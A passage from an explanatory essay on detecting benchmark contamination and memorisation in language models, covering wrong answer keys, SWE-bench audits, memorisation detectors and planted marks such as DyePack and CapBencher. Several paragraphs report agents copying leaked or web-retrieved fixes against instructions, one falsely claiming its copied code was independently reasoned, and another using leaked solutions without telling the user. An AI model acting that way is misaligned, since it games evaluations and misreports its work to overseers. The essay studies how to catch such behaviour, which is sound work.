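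ConSeC and BEM, two older systems, learned the task from labelled text that was separate from the test set, yet they matched 37% of the test set's old wrong labels. One likely reason is that the people who labelled the training and test text made similar mistakes. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the training text, it often replaced a word's most common meaning with a rarer one. ConSeC and BEM did better on the test sets after learning from the new labels.

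*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that on mislabelled test items in older machine-learning benchmarks, higher-capacity models matched the wrong labels more often than simpler models did, and the corrected labels less often. The higher-capacity models may have learned the labellers' habits, including their mistakes, from the training data. A high rate of matches with wrong labels can therefore have an innocent cause, especially if the same people labelled the training and test data.

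The low figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are weaker evidence against memorisation than they look. The lexicographers reviewed only labels that a panel of models built around GPT-5.5 had disputed. If GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, it would probably have agreed with it, and the lexicographers might never have seen that item. So many disputed labels do show that GPT-5.5 wasn't simply repeating the whole key. Claude Fable 5 is a somewhat better test, because Anthropic released it after the panel had chosen the items. But the leading models tended to agree with each other, so Fable 5 was likely to dispute the same items as GPT-5.5.

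Some of the corrected labels are also debatable. The three lexicographers all agreed on the exact meaning for only 35.5% of the items they reviewed. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", they agreed that "negotiation" meant the activity of negotiating. The old key and all three leading models in the study gave the meaning as a discussion intended to produce an agreement. The models could have memorised this label, but they could also have given it because it is a natural reading of the phrase.

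Inferring memorisation from a match with a wrong answer key is therefore sound in form but little tested. A better experiment would train copies of a model on a benchmark, including its wrong keys, and compare how often they gave those wrong answers with how often copies that hadn't seen the benchmark did. The two rates would give the likelihood ratio for a match with a wrong key. The experiment could start with the contaminated Llama 2 models that Xiao and Cheng studied, since some were trained on MMLU's test questions and MMLU-Redux identifies many of that benchmark's errors.

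### Answer thrashing

A wrong answer that a model has learned can also conflict with its reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reproduces part of a training trace in which the model calculated the area of a triangle. It correctly went from −½S = −12 to S = 24, but repeatedly wrote 48 as the answer. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and tried to correct itself several times. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

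Anthropic attributed the answer of 48 to a wrong training label. The right answer was 24, but the model had received a higher reward during training for answering 48. A model can therefore learn a wrong answer from rewards without ever reading the answer key, because training reinforces that answer whenever the model produces it.

Anthropic also traced the answer through the model's internal activity to a feature that promotes the output "48". This feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced an explanation that the standard answer to this classic problem was 48. Such tools can be misleading, but here their results were consistent with the record of the faulty reward.

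The later system card for Claude Mythos Preview corrected the general explanation, concluding that wrong labels don't always cause thrashing. Anthropic had also found thrashing in other situations, including on variable names in code. The model could have memorised a sequence of text that it kept reproducing in place of the intended text. If a model repeatedly wrote zeta instead of the intended name, that would suggest a memorised sequence, but it could have come from any text that used zeta. A wrong number identical to the one in a benchmark's answer key is much clearer evidence of its source, provided that control models don't produce it too.

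The prompt can cause a similar mismatch. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a study of reasoning models under pressure from users, some traces reached the right option but the models then gave a wrong one. This happened mostly when the user had suggested a specific wrong letter. In about 84% of these cases, the right letter was still the model's most probable choice when researchers tested the model right after its reasoning. Before attributing a mismatch to memorisation, an investigator should check whether the wrong answer was already in the conversation.

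Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, and about 70% less often for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers and gives the answer it intended, so an investigator who looked only at final answers would miss most episodes, including any in which the benchmark's wrong answer appeared in the trace before the model rejected it.

### Restoring a deleted wrong option

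Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an earlier test in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They removed one wrong option from each multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the missing option exactly 52% of the time and GPT-4 57% of the time.

A question's author can usually choose among many wrong options, so if a model reproduces a hidden one exactly, that can be good evidence that it has seen the question. But some options are easy to guess. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, many models will suggest 30 for the missing one. As with wrong keys, the investigator needs to know how often models that haven't seen the question produce the same option. Even a convincing result wouldn't show that the model had memorised the answer key, because the model could have read the questions and options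 without the answers.

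## What have audits of coding benchmarks found?

Coding benchmarks are a good place to look for copied solutions, because their gold patches are public and most bugs can be fixed in more than one way. The best known, SWE-bench, came out in 2023. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that developers have since resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a code change. Hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. The gold patch comes from the developers' own pull request, a proposed change that they merged on GitHub.

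In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair, a subset called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this subset because many of the remaining tests were unfair and every model it checked had memorized some of the problems or solutions.

### Tests that demand unstated details

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description doesn't, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentions. For example, one task describes a single bug in a function from SymPy, a mathematics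 library. The developers' pull request fixed three bugs in that function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed because of the other two.

A solver who relies on the description will usually fail these tests, so a pass is suspicious. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible.

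As with wrong answer keys, flawed problems can limit the highest possible score. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a perfect solver would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was below that, at 80.9%, but Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. To reach that score, Opus 5 must have passed at least 62 of the 82.

This doesn't prove that Opus 5 had memorised anything. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the ceiling holds only if they are impossible. A strong model might guess `get_annotation`, or notice the other two SymPy bugs while fixing the first. Checking whether a model remembers a gold patch requires looking at what it writes.

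### Asking models to recite the patch

OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe other models for what they had memorized about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received each problem's description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out this information from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its approach after each reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the ones it published.

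This procedure allowed up to 22,500 replies (500 problems, three models and 15 turns), so some would probably look impressive by luck. OpenAI published one strong example for each model but did not report how many problems produced one. Readers therefore have to judge each example on its own, and the examples differ a lot in quality.

The GPT-5.2 example concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its login function queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5 gave the task's ID and part of its title, and GPT-5.2 replied with a code change containing the condition `if username is None or password is None`. The gold patch contains exactly that condition. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch, but the condition is in a different place:

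| Step | Gold patch | GPT-5.2's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If there is no username, look for one among the other login details | Stop if the username or password is missing |
| 2 | Stop if the username or password is missing | If there is no username, look for one among the other login details |
| 3 | Query the database | Query the database |

The difference matters for websites that identify users by email address, because their code may pass the address to this function under the name "email". The gold patch finds the address in step 1, but GPT-5.2's version would stop before looking for it and reject the login. GPT-5.2 had labelled its code approximate.

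The condition itself also checks for a missing password, which looks like a sign of copying because the hint mentioned only the username. But a careful programmer might well check both, since the function needs both. The person who reported the bug might also have proposed this exact condition, so that it was part of the question. An investigator could give the same hint to models trained before the fix and count how many add the password check.

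The Claude Opus 4.5 example comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. GPT-5 prompted Opus 4.5 to quote a particular comment in the code word for word, along with the lines below it that the pull request had changed. Opus 4.5 quoted both correctly. A whole comment like that is too specific to guess, so the model must have seen this code before.

However, the gold patch deletes that comment and those lines. They were in Astropy before the fix, so they appear in any copy of the older version, including the file an agent working on the task would see. Opus 4.5 did add that the pull request had removed this behaviour, but GPT-5 had already said that the issue was about stopping it. The example is strong evidence that Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's code but hardly any evidence that it had seen the patch, because only text that the patch *adds* can show that.

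The Gemini 3 Flash example is the best of the three. GPT-5 gave it only the ID `django__django-11099` and asked for the task and its gold patch. Gemini replied that Django's rule for valid usernames wrongly allowed a line break at the end, and gave a patch that changed the right two lines, with the right line numbers. Many programmers would have made the same change, which replaces `$` with `\Z`, the usual way in Python to match only the very end of a string. But the subject of the task can't be inferred from the number 11099, so a model can connect the two only if it has seen them together, for example in the benchmark or on the pull request's page.

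OpenAI later ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer changes that often affect several files. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model recited a complete gold patch. If the prompting alone had produced the earlier matches, it should have produced them on SWE-bench Pro too. But a long patch is harder to recite than a two-line change, so part of the difference may be due to patch length rather than exposure.

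### Reciting a patch is different from copying it

A model that reproduces a gold patch on request has had access to it, but it may still solve the task without using the memorized patch. A model might also fail to reproduce a patch from its ID alone but do so when given the surrounding code, which is a much stronger cue than the ID.

The `edit_only` case is more relevant because GPT-5.2 mentioned that parameter while solving a task. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It probably learned of the parameter from release notes, which don't contain the code that implements it. This knowledge gave GPT-5.2 an unfair advantage on the tests, but nothing in the trace suggests that it copied the gold patch.

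*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tries to measure memorization across whole benchmarks. In one test, models must write the corrected version of a function without the information needed to work it out. Because models legitimately learn common coding patterns, the paper compares the results with those on other coding benchmarks. Up to 35% of five-word sequences matched on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 18% on the others. This suggests that models remember the projects in SWE-bench unusually well. But a correction usually leaves most of a function unchanged, so the overlap has the same weakness as the Astropy comment.

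### How often do ordinary patches match?

Submitted patches match the gold patch exactly more often than one might expect. The SWE-bench leaderboard team (2025) compared all the patches submitted for SWE-bench Verified with the gold patches. Its script deleted comments, ignored files the gold patch didn't change, and counted a match only if every block of the gold patch appeared word for word. Excluding one outlier, submissions matched on an average of 6.7% of the problems, or about 34 of the 500. The highest rate was 13%. On the full SWE-bench, the average was 2.45%.

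The models behind the submissions may have seen some of the gold patches, so these aren't proper control rates. But many fixes are only a line or two long, and different programmers will often write the same line, so one verbatim match on a short fix is weak evidence of copying.

The outlier was a submission called Honeycomb, which appeared to match the gold patch 78.7% of the time, far higher than the share of problems it had solved. A gold patch passes its own tests, so a system can't copy more gold patches than it solves problems if both figures cover the same problems. These figures covered different problems because the uploaded file contained 2,236 patches, and the leaderboard had correctly scored only the 500 that belonged to SWE-bench Verified. Of those 500, 16 matched, or 3.2%. Most of the other patches were probably gold patches that somebody had included by accident, so an investigator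 who saw only the 78.7% would have mistaken a file error for copying by the model.

The team now plans to question any submission that matches on more than 20% of problems. That threshold would catch another submission like Honeycomb but could easily miss real memorisation. If a model copied 50 gold patches and matched another 34 without copying, its match rate would be 16.8%, which is below the threshold. The script also deletes comments, which are among the better signs of copying.

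### Anthropic's memorisation auditor

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a detector that gives more weight to such details. A Claude model compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch came from memory. It looks for signs such as matching distinctive comments and identical code where other approaches were possible. Anthropic instructs it to discount any overlap that a competent solver would produce anyway. These are the two conditions for a mark, except that the model judges what a competent solver would write instead of counting it in control traces. A separate, simpler program flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch.

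Anthropic ran both detectors on every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models on three versions of SWE-bench. If either detector flagged any model's attempt at a problem, Anthropic treated the problem as possibly memorised and removed it for all three models. It then recalculated the scores. Nobody knows the right cutoff for the auditor's probability, so Anthropic repeated this across the whole range of cutoffs.

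At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original leads were 9.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 13.1 on Verified and 24.4 on Pro. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every other threshold, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement.

The 8% to 15% isn't an estimate of how many problems the models had memorised. Suppose each of three models attempts every problem five times, and the detectors wrongly flag 1% of patches. If these errors were independent, 14% of the problems would be removed even if no model had memorised any. Real errors would cluster on the same problems, so the figure would be lower, but removing a problem after a single flag will always discard some that no model had memorised.

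If a benchmark lost 15% of its problems and the lead fell by 3.5 points, the lead on the removed problems must have been about 23 points larger than on the rest. Anthropic acknowledges a similar pattern in its results and says it would fit with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models couldn't solve. But a stronger model might also gain most on hard problems whether or not it has seen them, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

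One case in the system card shows why it's worth reading the whole trace. Mythos Preview worked out a fix, built it and tested it. It seemed to recall the gold patch only after that, and its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions. Helper functions do part of the work of a larger function, and a programmer can usually divide that work in many ways. An auditor who compared only the two patches would therefore have good reason to suspect copying, but would be wrong to infer that Mythos Preview needed the gold patch to solve the problem. A vaguer memory may also have guided the first fix, and the trace wouldn't necessarily show this.

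### Does the threshold sweep answer the critics?

One objection to Anthropic's conclusion is that a filter can remove only the copies it detects. If a model writes a memorized solution in a different form, the auditor will give the patch a low score, and the problem will stay in the benchmark at almost every threshold.

In an invented example, a new model has memorised 100 of 500 problems and solves all of those, plus 60% of the other 400. An old model has memorised none of the problems and solves half of them. Of the 100 memorised patches, 40 contain obvious marks and score above 0.7, while the other 60 contain none and score 0.05.

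| Problems included | New model | Old model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Without the 40 marked copies | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Without all 100 memorised problems | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

Memorisation accounts for 8 points of the lead, but the filter removes only about 3. Every threshold between 0.05 and 0.7 would give the same result. That would show that the conclusion doesn't depend on the cutoff within that range, but not whether the auditor gives memorised patches high scores.

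Extremely strict thresholds would remove more of the hidden copies, but also nearly everything else, and Anthropic notes that the results become unstable once fewer than about 30 problems are left. A thoroughly reworded copy could still be among the last problems, since those are the ones where every patch looks least like the gold patch.

Copied solutions without telltale mistakes or oddities are probably common, even when the model disguises nothing. The Django username fix, for example, replaces one symbol with another in two places. If Gemini had produced that patch while solving the task, the auditor's instructions would have required it to ignore the match, because any competent solver might write the same thing. This rule is needed to avoid false alarms, but it prevents the auditor from detecting memorised solutions to problems with an obvious fix, though memory also helps least on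 those problems.

The objection is therefore correct about the sweep, but it doesn't show that memorisation explains the lead. Undetected memorisation could account for the whole lead on SWE-bench Pro only if Mythos Preview gained about 180 more problems from it than Opus 4.6 did. That is hard to believe for a benchmark of 731 problems, because the solutions are long and a model that copied them would have many chances to show detectable signs of copying. On SWE-bench Multilingual, 28 problems would be enough, which is much more plausible. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview improved by similar amounts on private benchmarks that were never in any training data. This is better evidence than the sweep because it doesn't depend on the detector. It supports the claim that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6, but not the exact score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

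Anthropic could answer the objection more directly by measuring how much the auditor misses. It calls the 0.7 threshold a high-recall setting, meaning it should catch most memorised patches, but gives no measured rate. As with wrong answer keys, it could train a copy of a model on the gold patches and count how many of that copy's patches the auditor flags. It could also measure the false alarm rate by running the auditor on problems written after a model's training.

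### Comments copied into security fixes

Some copied patches are much easier to recognise. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit by Endor Labs, a security company that tests how well coding agents write secure code. The instructions told the agents to rely on their own reasoning and not to recover an existing fix by any method. Endor Labs still confirmed 182 cases of what it calls cheating, and attributed 137 of them to memory.

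The best evidence was long comments reproduced word for word, strange phrasing and the occasional typo, which are the kinds of evidence that matter in other fields too. Some patches also contained the right CVE identifier, a catalogue number for a known security flaw, although the task hadn't mentioned it. In one case, from the publishing system Plone, an agent reproduced the original fix's lists of permitted and prohibited file types and its comments explaining how to control which files a browser may display.

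A CVE number is nearly impossible to guess, but it also appears in public security advisories, so on its own it shows only that the model recognised the flaw, much as `edit_only` shows that GPT-5.2 knew about a Django release. A long comment from the patch is better evidence that the model had seen the code, but the model may have seen the comment in a later version of the project rather than in the patch.

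Compagna reports no control rates, and the differences between agents are hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 had 28 confirmed cases in the program Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 had 7 in the program Cursor. Opus 4.8 may have memorised more fixes, but it may also write more comments, which would give it more chances to reveal what it has memorised. The count for a model that rarely comments would understate how much it has memorised.

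The audit also found an agent that gave a false account of its own work. Opus 4.8 was repairing Mako, a tool for generating web pages, when it found a corrected copy elsewhere in its workspace. It wrote that this copy confirmed "the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", but the log contained no earlier draft or plan. The agent then copied the code character for character, including a comment that refers to issue number 366. In the Mythos Preview case, by contrast, the log contained a working fix from before the match. Checking the log for such a draft is a better test of independence than relying on the model's own account.

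A model's failure to mention a leaked solution is also poor evidence that it didn't use one. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks with the solution left in the workspace, for example in a newer release of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

### Memory or a search engine?

A patch that matches the gold patch might come from a search during the task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the software company Cursor, used an automated auditor to read 731 logs of Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro, without information about which attempts had passed. In 57% of the logs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In 9%, it had searched the history stored in its copy of the project, which still included the later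 change that fixed the bug. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Jain then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Before the change, the agent had retrieved the fix for about 55% of all the problems and solved them. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those problems without copying the fix.

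Some of the remaining successes may still have come from memory. Blocking the web doesn't prevent this, and an agent that can't look up a fix has more reason to rely on what it remembers. A downloaded fix and a memorised one may be identical, so comparing the patch with the gold patch can't show which it was. An investigator who finds a match on SWE-bench Pro should check the log for searches before calling it memorisation.

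### What changed in later audits

Anthropic's later system cards include less about memorisation. The June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports 95.5% for Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified. It refers readers back to the screening for Mythos Preview and gives no new filtered scores beside the results. The July card for Opus 5 lists 96.0% on the same benchmark and mentions no screen beside the score. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified but still reported SWE-bench Pro, with no screen described beside the score.

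Anthropic also changed its description of SWE-bench Pro. In April, it wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", and from June it wrote "reduced" instead of "no". The second version is more accurate. *AgentSeal*, an audit of where the benchmark's contents appear in public, estimates that roughly 75% of the gold patches are visible in the main public version of their projects. For 148 of the 731 problems, the hidden tests are also visible in the original pull request. Models could therefore have had access to the solutions, but the audit doesn't show that any model trained on them.

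OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The audit assessed task quality and didn't look for memorised patches.

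Many of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro again have tests that demand unstated details, which gives an advantage to a model that knows the gold patch. But some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. This makes it unreliable to argue that an honest solver can't score above the share of tasks that aren't broken. OpenAI gives the best score so far as 80.3%, although 30% of the tasks are broken, and part of that score may come from the weak tests.

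Newly written tasks avoid the problem of public gold patches. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch, and Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on it. Anthropic's staff read the failed attempts and found valid solutions that had failed the hidden tests, because the tests often fit only one reference solution. Fable 5.1 sometimes failed a task because it had checked its inputs more carefully than the reference solution did.

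## Can marks be planted to catch copying?

A reference solution's author can plant a mark in it on purpose, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on accidental mistakes. Mapmakers have long drawn trap streets, which don't exist, so that a rival whose map shows one can't claim to have surveyed it. Dictionaries and encyclopedias have included fictitious entries for the same reason.

A telephone company in Kansas called Rural put invented people in its directory. In 1983 a rival, Feist, published a directory with 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Most of these matches proved little, since two accurate directories should agree about real people. But four of them were Rural's inventions, and Feist could hardly have found those by asking residents. (Rural still lost in the US Supreme Court, which ruled that copyright doesn't protect plain names and numbers.)

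A canary trap gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies the recipient it came from. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that the agency marks every copy of the Canadian province's voter list to show who received it. According to Global News, the marks include fake names. When a group called the Centurion Project put a voter database online, investigators matched its fake names to the copy given to the Republican Party of Alberta.

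Someone who publishes a reference solution could do the same by using zeta for the total in the copy on one website and kappa in the copy on another. A trace that used kappa would then point to the second website.

### Why the mark should be random

Someone who plants a mark at random knows how rare it is without collecting control traces, which an investigator needs for an accidental mark. Suppose the author of the pen solution draws the name of the total at random from a list of 1,000 words. An independent trace then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the drawn word. This is true even if every model tends to use the same name for the total, because that tendency can't affect the draw.

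If copiers keep the name 30% of the time, its likelihood ratio is at least 30% ÷ 0.1% = 300. The investigator still has to measure the 30%, but doesn't need control traces to estimate the 0.1%.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that random marks are one of the few sound ways to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text. Proof from ordinary text requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without that text, and outsiders can't retrain a large commercial model to find out. If the text contains a randomly chosen mark, they can instead compare the model's behavior on that mark with its behavior on other marks that could have been chosen.

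In one of their examples, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. An investigator ranks all the possible numbers by how probable the model considers them, and raises the alarm if the real one is among the top k. If X is the set of possible marks, then

> probability of a false alarm ≤ k ÷ (number of marks in X)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the probability that the planted number is among a model's top 1,000 by chance is at most one in a million. This holds only if the planted number is drawn uniformly and independently of the model.

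A trap with marks chosen by hand has no such guarantee. Daily Nous' *Am I the unethical one?* (2023) describes how Garret Merriam, a philosophy professor in California, posted a multiple-choice exam with wrong answers on a study website. Forty-five of its questions were also on his real exam. Forty of his 96 students gave at least 19 of the planted answers, which he calculated would happen by chance about 1 time in 100. About two thirds of the 40 confessed.

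Merriam's figure fits a 1 in 4 chance of a match on each question. But he had picked most of the planted answers because they were obviously wrong, so the 1 in 4 was an assumption. If he had drawn each planted answer at random from the four wrong options, no student who hadn't seen the planted exam would have had more than a 1 in 4 chance of a match on any question, however tempting some options were. The same formula would then have been guaranteed to hold.

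In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in each submitted paper telling a language model to include two phrases in its review, chosen at random from a list of 170,000. They found the phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

The probability of drawing any given pair of phrases is below 1 in 10 billion. An honest review can have a higher chance of matching, because it may contain several phrases from the list. If it contained 20, the probability would be about 1 in 75 million. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one false accusation across all the reviews covered by the ban. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which introduced the method, reports no false positives in more than 10,000 reviews.

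### DyePack

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, plant wrong answers in a benchmark to detect models that have trained on it. The name comes from the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The method has five steps:

1. The benchmark's maker writes several trigger phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and adds each one to a different group of questions.
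2. For each phrase, the maker draws one of the possible answers at random. If the draw gives option C, the published key lists C for every question with that phrase, whether or not it is right.
3. The maker mixes these questions with the ordinary ones and publishes the benchmark.
4. To test a model, the maker asks it the planted questions and finds the answer it gives most often for each phrase.
5. The maker counts the phrases for which this answer is the one in the key.

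The method uses the most common answer, so a model doesn't have to reproduce the planted answer every time. The method also needs only the model's answers, not its internal probabilities.

Suppose there are B phrases and K possible answers. For a model that hasn't seen the key, each phrase has a 1 in K chance of matching, so the probability of at least τ matches is

> Pr(at least τ) = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)ⁱ × (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from τ to B

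With eight phrases and ten possible answers, the probability of at least seven matches is

> 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.4 million

This is the same kind of calculation as in error similarity analysis for exams, but 1/K comes from the maker's draw instead of an assumption about how students make mistakes. It therefore doesn't matter if models share mistakes or prefer certain options. A model that answers A to everything still has only a 1 in 10 chance of matching each phrase.

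Cheng and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They replaced a tenth of the items in three datasets with planted ones and trained each model for one pass over the modified data. The Alpaca dataset has open-ended tasks instead of multiple-choice questions, so its ten possible "answers" were ways of opening a reply, such as "I love questions like this!".

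| Dataset | Possible answers | Fewest matches by a trained model | Probability by chance | Most matches by an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 7 of 8 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 of 8 |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 of 8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 of 8 |
| Alpaca | 10 | 4 of 6 | 0.127% | 1 of 6 |

One phrase would not have been enough, because when only one was planted in MMLU-Pro, two of the five untrained models matched it by chance. Adding more phrases doesn't always help, because each then appears in fewer questions and the model has less chance to learn it. On Alpaca, Llama-2 matched four phrases whether six or eight were planted.

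Detection was somewhat harder when the planted benchmark was a small part of the training data. Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard, and the trained models matched five to eight of the eight phrases. Even five matches would occur by chance only about 4 times in 10,000. But developers train large models on far more text, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test the method at that scale.

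The models also answered without writing any reasoning first. A model that works through each question might reach the right answer and ignore the phrase, even if it had memorised the planted key. So although DyePack firmly limits false accusations, it is not guaranteed to catch a contaminated model.

### CapBencher

A benchmark can contain random marks without containing wrong answers. Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane describe one method in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark* (ICML workshop, 2025) and the full paper, *CapBencher* (ICML 2026). The benchmark's maker changes each question to have several correct answers, then publishes only one of them, chosen at random.

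For example, "What is 3 times 6?" becomes a request to work out the answer and add a number chosen at random from 1, 5, 10 and 15. The answers 19, 23, 28 and 33 are then all correct, but the key might list only 28. A model that can multiply has a 1 in 4 chance of matching it.

If question j has mⱼ equally likely answers and there are N questions, the highest score an honest model can expect is

> ceiling = (1/N) × Σ 1/mⱼ, summed over all the questions

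The ceiling is 50% with two answers to every question and 25% with four. A score well above the ceiling suggests that information about the key has leaked. Accidental errors in a key also create a ceiling, but someone has to find the wrong answers before it can be used.

An honest model can still exceed the ceiling by luck, so Ishida and colleagues use a binomial test. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two correct answers each, and a model matches the key on 560. A perfect but honest model would average 500 matches, and would get 560 or more only about once in 12,000 attempts. A weaker honest model would do so even less often.

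The researchers trained models further on the published answers, and the test detected the contamination once the models scored far enough above 50%. It also worked when models were trained on a translation of the benchmark, especially into a similar language. In another experiment, the researchers simulated a developer who repeatedly submits models to a private leaderboard and keeps the one that scores best. This also pushed the score above 50%, although no model had been trained on the answers. A score above the 50% ceiling therefore shows that information about the answer key reached the developer or the model, but not that the model was trained on it.

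The test can miss a contaminated model that isn't very capable. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the published answers and can solve 70% of the other questions. With two answers per question, its expected score is

> 20% + 80% × 70% × ½ = 48%

This is below the ceiling of 50%. With four answers per question, the same model would score 34%, well above the ceiling of 25%. Ishida and colleagues found that a lower ceiling generally reveals contamination after less training, but it also makes uncontaminated models harder to compare. If the ceiling were 2%, even large differences in ability would change the score by only about one percentage point.

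### Changing a solution at random

DyePack and CapBencher test whether a model has seen a benchmark's answer key. A similar method can test whether a model's reasoning follows a particular solution.

In August 2008, Slovakia's state weather service suspected a commercial website of copying its data. It changed its published temperature for Mount Chopok from 9.5 °C to 1 °C, and soon the website showed 1 °C too. With a reasoning trace, an investigator can change the slip, name or detour in the reference solution and see whether new traces show the same change.

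For the pen problem, the investigator could write a second version of the solution that calls the total kappa and is otherwise identical. The model then solves the problem 200 times, and a random draw decides which version goes into each prompt. Here are invented results for two models, one that copies from the solution and one that simply likes the name zeta:

| Name in the solution | Copying model writes "zeta" | Model with a habit writes "zeta" |
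|---|---|---|
| zeta | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| kappa | 1 of 100 | 29 of 100 |

The first row alone isn't enough to tell the two models apart. The second row shows that changing one word in the solution reduced the copying model's use of zeta by 29 percentage points, while the other model's use differed by only one point.

A common source such as the old workbook could explain why the trace and the reference solution both use the name zeta, but not why the model stops using it when the investigator puts kappa in the prompt. Randomly assigning the two versions also rules out other explanations, such as a software update halfway through the experiment, because an update would affect both groups of traces. Runs with another problem's solution are also a useful control, but that solution differs from the original in many ways, whereas the zeta and kappa versions differ in a single word.

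The investigator should randomize the slip and the detour separately. One version might give the total as 94 instead of 86 and end with 94 − 19 = 75. Another might split each box into three packs of 4 instead of two half-boxes of 6. If the traces follow the changes to the detour but usually correct the total to 84, the model is copying the method and checking the arithmetic. The investigator should keep traces that miss the gold answer of 67, because discarding them would remove every trace that followed the altered solution to 75.

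This experiment measures what a model tends to do, which may not be what it did in an earlier trace. But if the prompt for a trace already contained a random version of the solution, that trace can provide evidence by itself. Ten possible names, five wrong totals and three detours make 150 combinations, so a trace that ignored the solution would have at most a 1 in 150 chance of matching all three features.

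Copying from a memorised solution is harder to test for because the marks have to be chosen at random before training. Researchers could train copies of a model on differently marked versions of a solution and check whether each copy reproduces the marks from its own version. Someone who publishes a solution can choose its marks only once, so they need to choose from a long list to make a chance match unlikely.

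Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the slip, name or detour in a reference solution and counts how often traces follow it. Some experiments come close:

- *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of a model's own reasoning and leaves the question unchanged. If the answer then changes, the hint is the likely cause.
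- *RFEval* (2026) gives models flawed reasoning. Some responses follow it to a wrong answer, some correct the flaw openly, and others correct it without saying so.
- *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swaps the reference answers given to models that grade other models' work. The graders often rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference.

The last two results suggest that a wrong number may be a poor mark to plant, because a capable model can replace it with the correct one. A name, such as "kappa" for the total, is probably better because it doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned.

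### Costs and objections

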